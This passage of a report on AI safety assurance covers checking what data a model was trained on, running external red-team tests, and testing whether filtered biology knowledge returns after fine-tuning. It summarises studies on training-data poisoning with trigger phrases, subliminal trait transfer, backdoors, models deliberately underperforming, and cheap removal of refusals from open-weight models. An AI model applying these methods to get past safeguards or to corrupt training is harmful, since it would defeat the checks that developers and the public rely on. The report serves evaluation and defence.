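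No comparable experiment shows how much access to training data a reviewer needs, but it is sensible to start from the developer's claim here too. If a developer claims that it excluded a particular website, searching the data by web address may be enough. If it claims that its filter catches 95 per cent of hazardous biology, a reviewer needs to test the filter on suitable documents, and even complete access to the model is a poor substitute for that test.

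### Proving which data a model was trained on

A reviewer with a complete copy of a collection still needs evidence that the model was trained on it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed ways for a developer to provide it. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in order, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It also commits to the random seed that determines the order of the data, so it can't later choose an order that hides something. A verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training, and compares the results.

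Repeating every stretch of training would take as much computation as the original run, so Choi and colleagues added a check that takes less. Models temporarily overfit to data they were just trained on. If the developer claims that a batch of documents came just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict those documents a little better than otherwise expected. In their experiments, this helped expose false transcripts, including those produced by all the attacks known from earlier research. But the verifier needs to see the data and the checkpoints, and could still miss a small secret addition to the data.

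Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same model, because different processors round numbers differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a later improvement in which the developer logs certain rounding decisions so that a verifier can reproduce the run exactly on another type of processor. The paper demonstrates this on an image model and a small version of GPT-2, both tiny compared with current commercial models.

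Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs of training, which would let a developer prove that it trained a model correctly on a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the data or the model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), proving one training step for a network of 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were almost 700 times that size, and training a model takes many thousands of steps.

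A more practical option today is a tamper-evident log. The training software can record a hash of each block of data as it loads it, and the developer can give the hashes to an outsider before anyone asks questions. If the developer later provides altered data, the hashes won't match. The log doesn't prove that the developer recorded every block, but checking some of the model's checkpoints, as Choi and colleagues propose, would make an omission harder to hide.

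### The remaining limits and some replies

Showing that a document was in the training data is much easier than showing that it wasn't. One convincing match can establish presence, but a search may miss a document that was paraphrased or translated. Reviewers with the full collection can therefore best make a narrower claim, that it contains no exact or near copy of a listed document. For hazardous material that nobody has listed, they can estimate the filter's recall but can't certify that nothing got through.

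A reviewer may also see data from only some stages of training. A developer could let the reviewer inspect its filtered pretraining data and then train on unfiltered specialist text, customer conversations or output from another model. The reviewer should ask for a list of every dataset used at every stage, with hashes, and check it against the training log. The reviewer can also compare the inspection files with the developer's public EU summary, which covers all stages. If user data appears in the summary but not in the files, the reviewer can ask for it.

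Secrecy, privacy and the law prevent many reviewers from getting a copy of the data. Some of these restrictions protect other people, such as patients whose records are in the data, so a reviewer shouldn't treat every refusal as evasion. Often the reviewer doesn't need a copy. A search can answer a question about a particular source, and an enclave can return counts without revealing the documents. The developer can use hash matching to check for known abuse images. The reviewer's report should state which restrictions applied and which questions they left unanswered.

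Even with every document available, a reviewer may not be able to predict what a model will learn from them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code, and the model could then identify that city as Paris. A model might similarly work out a dangerous method from harmless papers that each contain part of it. Treutlein and colleagues found such inferences unreliable, especially in smaller models, so removing explicit instructions may still make a dangerous ability much harder to acquire. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the relationship between training data and the abilities that emerge from it as an unsolved problem. The practical response is to test the finished model for dangerous abilities as well as inspecting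 the data.

A few hundred deliberately harmful documents can also be enough to change how a model behaves. Researchers at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They found that 250 planted documents were enough to teach models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

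A reviewer who read 3,000 random documents from a billion would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Software could scan the whole collection and might well notice the gibberish in these documents, but a careful attacker could write something less obvious. The developer can also limit who can add text, record where each document came from, and test the model for hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues studied a fairly harmless behaviour, and their result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a more complex one or to poison a much larger model.

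Some harmful data may look innocuous even to a reviewer who reads all of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The same method also passed on harmful tendencies, even after they removed numbers with bad associations such as 666. No expert could label these sequences as hazardous, because the numbers mean nothing to a human reader.

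Traits generally did not pass from the model that generated the data to the model trained on it when the two came from different base models. Reviewers should therefore ask which model generated any artificial training data and whether it shares a base with the model being trained. The EU template already requires providers to name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate training data, and to give some information about any other models they used. A reviewer can use that record to test the model that generated the data for traits it might have passed on.

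## Commissioning an external red-team test

A developer that wants outsiders to attack a finished model has to make most of the important decisions before testing starts. OpenAI has hired outside experts to test its models since early 2022, beginning with the image generator DALL·E 2, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's procedure. OpenAI chooses testers to suit the questions it wants answered, decides which versions of the model they will get, and gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their findings. Afterwards, it sorts the findings and turns some of them into repeatable tests.

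Those four steps leave out several things a buyer needs, including a definition of failure agreed in advance, a fixed number of hours, and a retest after the developer makes its fixes. The buyer should add them to the contract, because they are hard to negotiate once there are results to dispute.

### Writing the question

The question "Is the model safe?" is too vague to test. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area of testing a starting hypothesis about what the risk is, who would cause it and who would suffer from it. A testable question might be whether someone with a biology degree and an ordinary subscription can get laboratory help from the released product that they could not easily find with a search engine. From this question, the testers know whom to imitate, which product to use and what to compare it with.

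The developer's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is supposed to do. But outsiders should be free to add to the list. People testing GPT-4o's speech feature for OpenAI found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies, which a list of questions written beforehand could easily have missed. A sensible contract reserves some hours for open-ended exploration and requires those findings to be reported separately, since they come from wherever the testers happened to look.

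If nobody wrote a proper question for the testers to answer, the final report will probably list subjects such as cybersecurity and extremism, but not what the testers were trying to find out about them.

### Choosing testers: the Amazon Nova example

Few organisations have the expertise to assess both hate speech and nuclear smuggling. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, a technical report by Amazon (2025), describes how the company divided red-team testing among specialists.

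| Tester | Subject | Method | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, a content-moderation firm | Hate speech, political misinformation, extremism, attempts to manipulate the model, and other areas | More than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories | None |
| Deloitte | Biology | 30 questions, with further probing of worrying answers | None |
| Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Chemistry | Manual tests on buying and remotely mixing chemicals, and automated tests on 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals | In a test on hazard labels, accuracy was consistent between single questions and longer conversations |
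| Nemesys Insights | Radiological and nuclear material | Planning exercises with eight experts, then scored prompts and uplift studies | None |

The methods suit different purposes. ActiveFence's thousands of prompts could cover many kinds of bad behaviour, most of which a trained reader can recognise quickly. Deloitte's biologists asked far fewer questions but scored each answer for scientific accuracy and for usefulness to someone who wanted to do harm. Both scores are needed because an accurate answer may contain only what is already in a textbook, and an answer that looks alarming may be wrong.

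Nemesys organised its eight experts into two teams and gave them two scenarios about illicit radioactive material, with a six-hour planning cycle. Experts can point out where a model helped them and where it wasted their time. But two teams and two scenarios give only four combinations, too few to separate the model's effect from the skill of each team. The participants also had operational and technical knowledge, so the exercise can't show how much the model would help a novice. An uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without a model, could measure this if it recruited novices. Amazon mentions uplift studies by Nemesys but doesn't give their size or outcome.

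Amazon leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the outside testing. It doesn't say which of the five Nova models (three that write text and two that make images or video) each organisation tested, or whether the separate moderation models that screen prompts and replies were switched on. It says it revised the models in response to the testers' feedback, but gives no number of successful attacks, no severity grades and no list of fixes. There are good reasons to keep details of nuclear scenarios secret, but it is harder to see how knowing what share of the hate-speech prompts worked would help an attacker.

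Amazon says it selected these partners for their standing in the industry, their work with other developers and their contributions to standards. These criteria are reasonable, but they concern reputation more than suitability for a particular test. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' languages, locations and occupations. A poorly chosen team's report may detail the testers' credentials but contain no findings for the languages or professions of most of the developer's expected users.

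Testers who see unreleased models early may gain an advantage in their own research or business, as Ahmad and colleagues warn, and those who work with several developers may carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. The contract should require testers to declare such interests.

### Deciding what access to give

The same tester can reach very different conclusions depending on which version of the model they use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testing arrangements by how much access the tester has to the model. It classes ordinary questioning before release as black-box access, even with the safeguards off. It classes fine-tuning as grey-box access and full access to the model's internal calculations as white-box access.

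| Access | What testers can do | What a successful test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send requests with every safeguard on | An attacker can get past the product's safeguards |
| Safeguards off | Question a version that doesn't refuse, with the screening software disabled | How much help the model gives once the safeguards have failed |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model on their own examples | What a user who can retrain the model might get from it |
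| Internal signals | Read and alter the model's calculations as it works | Abilities or tendencies that don't appear in its answers |

Unsuccessful tests support weaker conclusions than successful ones. Even with the safeguards off, testers may get nothing dangerous because they prompted the model poorly. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which techniques they know. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase.

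Testers who can see the model's written reasoning can sometimes tell whether it couldn't answer or was holding back. Fine-tuning gives a better estimate of the most the model could do and is especially relevant to open-weight models. Whether retraining can restore knowledge that a filter removed is a separate test. With grey-box access, testers may also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, which lets them measure small differences in behaviour directly instead of asking the same question hundreds of times.

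Testers who can examine a model's internal signals might be able to tell when it is deliberately performing badly in tests. Researchers have shown the value of this approach on open models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial one. Developers worry that testers could use this access to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can let testers run approved tools on its servers or premises without handing over the parameters.

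The results also depend on the model's stage of development. A model that has not been through post-training is harder to use and may appear less capable than it is. A version close to release gives more representative answers but may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the finished product. Only the released system has every safeguard, but the public is already using it by the time outsiders test it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore match the version to the purpose of the test. A developer that wants to test both the model's capabilities and its safeguards will need to provide at least two versions.

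Testers can do more with any of these versions if they also know something about the training data. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose, at a minimum, which topics and sources they excluded and which dual-use topics (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) they kept. A developer could go further and share its estimate of how much dual-use material got past the filter, which would help testers concentrate on the subjects where the filter was weakest. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that appeared to have gone beyond the minimum.

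Developers have been more open about their safeguards. OpenAI says it worked with UK AISI and its American counterpart to red-team its safeguards against biological misuse. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the two institutes several versions of their screening classifiers, along with details such as known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. A tester can use the scores to see that an attack nearly worked and improve it, whereas an ordinary user sees only a refusal.

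A conclusion that the testers' access does not support is one of the easier faults to spot in a published report. Usually, the developer cites a high refusal rate, measured with the safeguards on, as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A report may also use one product name for several versions, so that nobody can tell which one the testers attacked.

### Agreeing what counts as a violation

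Testers and developers often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. After a campaign, OpenAI staff work out which findings fall under existing policies and whether those findings violate them. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. Exploratory work has to be judged afterwards in this way, because nobody can write a rule for a problem they haven't thought of. But a pass-or-fail test, like a filter check, needs a written rule before anyone sees the results.

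The parties should first test the rule on a few dozen examples. In chemistry, a general account of how nerve agents affect the body might be acceptable, while instructions for making one would be a violation. The difficult cases lie in between, such as an answer that gives three correct steps out of ten, or a refusal followed by the requested information. The rule should also cover dangerous answers that are wrong, because they show that the safeguard failed even though they may not help an attacker.

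The test also needs to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would produce no violations but would be useless to people with legitimate questions, such as toxicology students. Amazon's automated testing measured false refusals as well as harmful answers. A human team can do the same by pairing each forbidden request with a legitimate one on the same subject.

When the parties skip this step, the report tends to give a count of "policy violations" without stating the policy. A reader then can't tell whether the count is low because the model rarely produces harmful output or because the policy is lenient.

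### Setting the hours and the budget

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is enough for most outside evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues adopt this as their minimum. Evaluators have often had less time. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on tools they already own, and lack the time to build new ones or rerun a test that went wrong.

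A longer test requires the developer to assign staff to support it and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer apply to the version released to the public. A developer with a fixed launch date can partly make up for a short test by giving testers deeper access or better documentation, but they need time to use those as well.

The budget has to include grading. If two experts each spend ten minutes per answer on 600 answers, grading takes 200 hours and may cost more than writing the prompts. The budget also has to cover care for the testers, who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading the model's answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent, and the experience of the Kenyan labellers who read violent text for OpenAI shows why the contract should include them.

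Readers of a red-team report should look for the start and end dates and the number of hours worked, because "no significant issues found" could describe two months of work by a dozen specialists or an afternoon of work by one.

### Containing the test and recording every attempt

Some models can now run programs and use the internet. To test whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it something to attack. They normally build an imitation network and cut it off from the outside. If the network is configured wrongly, the model may reach real computers whose owners never agreed to take part. The model may have no reliable way to tell these from the imitation ones, which are designed to look real.

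The contract should name the person responsible for isolating the test environment, particularly where one company supplies the model and another runs the network. That person can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test begins, and again after any change to the settings. The network should block every outgoing connection that the test doesn't need. Software should stop the run if the model makes an unexpected connection, since a person may not notice in time. The parties also need to agree who will warn the owner of any outside system the model reaches.

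Testers still need good records. If they discover in September that a setting was wrong in April, they must be able to check what the model touched in every run in between. For that they need the commands it ran, the replies it received and a log of network traffic from equipment the model could not alter, because a summary that the model "completed the task" is no help. An outsider can also use these records to check whether the developer and the testing firm are describing the same events correctly.

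Ordinary conversations need less, but the principle is the same. OpenAI asks testers to record each prompt and response, the kind of problem, its level of risk, and how they decided on that level. A record that someone can recheck later should also include:

- the exact version of the model, and the hidden instructions it was running under;
- which safeguards were on;
- the settings that control how random its answers are;
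- the date, the time and the tester;
- attempts that failed, and attempts that the tester abandoned.

The interface affects how much of the testing is recorded automatically. If testers connect their own software to the model, the software can log everything. The ordinary product gives a better idea of what users will experience, but testers may have to copy their conversations by hand, and will be tempted to copy only the interesting ones. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers to the same prompt side by side, which makes inconsistent behaviour easier to notice.

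The testing organisation should keep its own copy of the results. Results stored only on the developer's machines can disappear, as the *New York Times*'s experts discovered when they searched OpenAI's training data. The copy needs strong security, because a complete record of successful attacks shows how to repeat them.

A report based on poor records may consist of a few striking conversations. They prove that the failures can happen, but nobody can work out how often or under what conditions.

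### Why a count of successful attacks is not a rate

Suppose two firms test the same model and each reports 40 successful attacks, one from 200 attempts and the other from 20,000. Their success rates are 20 per cent and 0.2 per cent, but the results look identical if the reports give only the number of successes.

The success rate and the number of attempts may not be enough to judge a model's safeguards, because they don't show how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose testers try each of 50 forbidden requests 20 times, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 4 per cent. If all 40 successes came from two requests, the safeguards held every time for the other 48, and the model has a narrow weakness that the developer may be able to fix. If each success came from a different request, the safeguards failed on 80 per cent of the requests, and the model is unreliable across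 most of what was tested.

A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A red team's success rate also does not measure how often ordinary users will see harmful output. Skilled testers repeat what works, so their rate rises as they learn. Amazon's automated system does this by design. It generates new prompts from examples that people have already flagged, keeps those that produce a forbidden response, and uses them to generate the next batch. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of prompts that succeed depends on how long the system has been running.

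The rule of three assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply to a large set of hostile prompts. If 9,700 random attempts had all failed, a developer could be fairly confident that the true success rate was below about 0.03 per cent. But ActiveFence's 9,700 prompts were not a random sample of what attackers will try, and no such sample exists. A developer that wants a rate it can compare over time should run a fixed list of prompts a fixed number of times, separately from the open search for new attacks.

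### Grading severity

Each successful attack needs a severity grade, because one complete set of instructions for a weapon may matter more than forty insults. A scale of low, medium and high is enough if it comes with written examples of each level. Graders should consider how much the answer would help someone cause harm, how skilled the attacker had to be, and whether the attack works reliably. Serious cases need two independent graders, as in a filter check, and neither should know which version of the model produced the answer.

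Suitable graders are getting harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues expected that as models learned to reason about more advanced subjects, people would need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer was. A tester with general training can recognise an extremist slogan, but may be unable to tell a working laboratory protocol from one that only looks plausible. Weak grading often appears in the published report as an average. An average severity of 1.3 out of 5 could conceal a single 5, the result the developer most needs to deal with.

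### Fixing, retesting and publishing

Testers of an early DALL·E model found they could get sexually explicit pictures by describing them in terms of harmless things that look similar. OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. For DALL·E 3, it also used testers' prompts as the starting point for an automated test. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like them, and a classifier checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused or safely rewritten each one. OpenAI could then easily repeat the test on later versions.

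A retest should include the original attacks, new variations by people who haven't seen the fix, and harmless requests on the same subjects. If none of the 40 original attacks works after the fix but 12 of 40 new variations do, the developer has blocked particular wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. If the model now refuses a third of the harmless requests, the fix has made the product worse for legitimate users. Readers can't rule out either outcome if a report states that "all identified issues were addressed" but gives no retest figures.

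Red-teaming is becoming more automated. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a model trained to attack the company's other models. OpenAI said it built the model because existing red-teaming methods did not scale and its latest models already scored near the maximum on common robustness tests. A near-perfect score on one of those tests is therefore weak evidence that a new model is robust. Automated attackers can produce variations faster than any human team, but they don't replace outsiders who ask questions the developer never considered, and a developer's own attack model is not an independent check.

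The developer and the testers should agree before the work begins on who may publish what. A useful report includes the question being tested, the testers, the model versions and safeguards, the dates and hours of testing, the rule for what counts as a violation, the number of attempts and successes, the severity grades and the retest results. The developer can publish all of this without the wording of dangerous prompts. It should also date the findings, because the model, its safeguards or its tools may have changed a month later.

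### The law on testing for child sexual abuse material

Trying to get a model to produce images of child sexual abuse is a crime in many countries, whatever the tester's motive. British law has treated realistic computer-made images much like photographs since 1994, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A tester whose attack succeeded could therefore possess an illegal image. *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), by the British campaign group CARE, says that developers have been unable to do this kind of safety testing as a result.

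The British government plans to authorise certain testers. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025), written by a Home Office minister in November 2025, set out amendments to a criminal justice bill that would create a "technology testing defence". The defence would cover tests for child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. CARE expected technology companies and child-protection charities to be able to take part. The government also wanted the power to make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the safety conditions.

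The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the testing defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators of this kind for purposes such as testing. The defence therefore protects nobody until a minister uses that power, and then only the organisations that have permission. A developer in Britain should have that permission in writing before testing starts.

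Section 72 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), will make it an offence to make, adapt or possess a tool designed for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In late August 2026, the official text still marked the section as not in force. A red team that fine-tuned an ordinary image model to see whether it could produce such images might well be covered by the ban on adapting such a tool. People who can prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime have a defence to this offence, but that defence does not cover possessing the images generated.

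American law is stricter. As Meta told Thorn, it forbids attempts to create child sexual abuse material even as a test, so an American developer can't lawfully hire a red team to try. A British authorisation may not help a company whose staff or servers are in the United States, and a developer working in both countries would need legal advice on each.

Developers can still test parts of the system. They can check separately whether an image model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children, since a model that can do both may be able to combine them. They can also test the classifier that screens requests while it is disconnected from the image generator, so that no picture can result, though they should take legal advice even on that. These checks give indirect evidence of what the complete system would do. If a report says that outsiders tested a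 model for child sexual abuse material, readers should find out which of these methods they used and under what legal authority.

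## Testing whether filtered knowledge can be restored

A red team tests a model in its current form, but the developer of an open-weight model also needs to know what a determined person could turn it into by retraining it. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra describes how her team there tampered with several open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the safeguards that made the models refuse certain questions.

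An attacker who removes the refusals from a well-filtered model should gain very little, because the model never learned the dangerous material. An outside reviewer therefore has to test whether the knowledge is really missing and how hard it would be to restore.

### Refusal, ignorance, relearning and supplied facts

A filtered model may refuse a dangerous question or not know the answer. If it doesn't know, an attacker can try to teach it the answer by fine-tuning, or supply the missing facts in the prompt or through a search tool. Each possibility needs a separate test.

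| What the tester does | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Removes the refusals | Whether the model had the knowledge but declined to use it |
| Compares the model with an unfiltered one, both without refusals | Whether the filter left the model ignorant |
| Fine-tunes the model on the kind of material the filter removed | How much data and computing it takes to teach the missing knowledge |
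| Puts the facts in the prompt or adds a search tool | Whether the model can use knowledge it never learned |

Testers should address refusals first, because a low score can reflect either refusal or ignorance. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI give an example. The released version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts. Some of that gain was new ability, but the original zero wasn't evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

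Outside testers can separate a model's own behaviour from the effects of its safeguards if the developer gives them several variants of the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, tested variants of a closed OpenAI model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The variants shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. With the screening software off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with access only to those would have missed the weakness.

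### Retraining the models from *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of biology papers. Two passes through the collection came to about 305 million tokens and took 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after a batch of text. They ran this attack four times, training all the model's parameters in two runs and only a small set of added parameters in the other two.

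The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end. In earlier research, attackers had needed at most several hundred steps, and sometimes only a few dozen, to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

This test was severe in one respect, because the collection includes the papers behind the exam questions, and few real attackers would have study material so well matched to the exam. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that their attacks give only a lower bound on what someone could get out of the models, since a different method might work better. They also stopped at 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much more training it would have taken to close the gap.

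Companies that download an open model often retrain it for harmless reasons, and this can damage its safeguards too. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, the post-training method they had compared with filtering, quickly stopped working. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering was the most resistant defence against every form of tampering they tried except one, which altered the model's internal calculations as it answered. With this alteration, the filtered models did surprisingly well on questions that displayed the four options, but not on the version that hid them. The researchers suspect that the alteration brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

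The same problem can make fine-tuning seem to restore more knowledge than it does. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, hoping that training on the false versions would make a model harder to teach the truth. Instead, this training often raised the filtered models' scores. The false papers should not have taught the models correct answers, so the researchers suspect that biology-themed text helped them exploit clues in the questions. A careful tester would therefore repeat any fine-tuning attack with incorrect or irrelevant documents, to see how much of the gain comes from something other than recovered knowledge.

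### Supplying the missing facts

If the filtered facts fit in the prompt, an attacker can supply them there instead of training the model on them. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the prompt contained only the question and the options. In the open-book version, it also contained the abstract, which included the answer.

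The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filter largely prevented the models from using the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Claude was told to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can read a hazardous fact and repeat it, but not that it could use the fact to plan an experiment.

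O'Brien and colleagues also argued that a search tool adds little danger, because anyone who can give a model a search tool can search without the model. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that passes on what it finds, but weaker for a model that can work on a research task for hours, since much of the help then comes from combining sources and solving problems. A reviewer should test a filtered model with the tools an attacker could attach to it, which for an open-weight model means almost any tool.

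### The protein-model study

In October 2026, researchers from UK AISI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested filtering on protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' parameters. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release.

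The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. The researchers counted a filtered model as recovered once it performed as well as the unfiltered model of the same size.

Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. The researchers measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins, but the filtered ones by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins both improved by about 0.23, so the filter did almost no damage there.

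The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld, which restored nearly all the lost performance. The table shows the computing needed to restore the models' ability to predict viral sequences. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The study gives the cost for the largest model as 47 to 79 dollars, and the other costs in the table use the same price of 4 dollars an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor.

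| Parameters | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The range for the largest model is wide because the researchers measured its progress at only four points. Retraining made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

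Some of the lost performance came back even without viral data. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63 per cent of the gap between its original score on viral mutations and the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. Still, a filter may lose some of its effect even if an attacker never obtains the excluded data.

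The researchers trained each model only once, used a single model design, and tried only one form of retraining, so more efficient attacks may exist. Their tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. The share of pretraining data needed for recovery grew with model size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found in language models. The researchers suggest that the increasing resources needed for recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but that is uncertain.

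### Why a filter can be the most resistant safeguard and still be cheap to undo

The protein researchers also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which the protein researchers take to be the total for all four runs. On that reading, a single run that changes all the parameters takes about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

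If each run had taken 17 hours, the cost would be 170 dollars. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs. At the processor speed assumed in the protein study, one H100 would need a little over 10 hours.

This attack did not fully reverse the filtering. The run that O'Brien and colleagues carried out costs fifty dollars, and their filtered models were still behind the unfiltered ones when it ended. Ten times as much training would cost about 500 dollars, but nobody has shown that it would be enough to close the gap.

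Filtering withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while other safeguards failed within hundreds. But for most attackers, either amount of fine-tuning takes few resources. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to continue for thousands more. Their model was originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used.

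Both cost estimates assume the attacker already has suitable data. This is reasonable for protein models, because most relevant sequences are public. For a language model, somebody has to select the right texts, and O'Brien and colleagues think this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They base this on what WMDP cost to make. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, but they note that researchers don't yet understand how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well the attack works.

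A reviewer's report should therefore list the costs of computing, data and skilled labour separately, along with the level of performance reached. A report that gives only the number of training steps makes a filter seem stronger than it is, while one that gives only the cost of computing makes it seem weaker. If data is the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge, restricting access to the most dangerous datasets would also keep a filter effective for longer, and the protein researchers recommend considering such controls.

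### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered harmful content from the pretraining data by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half.

They then tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. The attacker they imagined had strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train the model to stop refusing. They also trained one version to do better at biology using a web browser, and another to break into computer systems.

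Refusals fell to nearly zero. The biology version did very well on written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b also did not reach "High" in either biology or cybersecurity.

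OpenAI also concluded that the release would not greatly advance what open models could do in biology, because existing open models already scored nearly as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the existing models for the comparison, so the results probably understate how dangerous an attacker could make those models.

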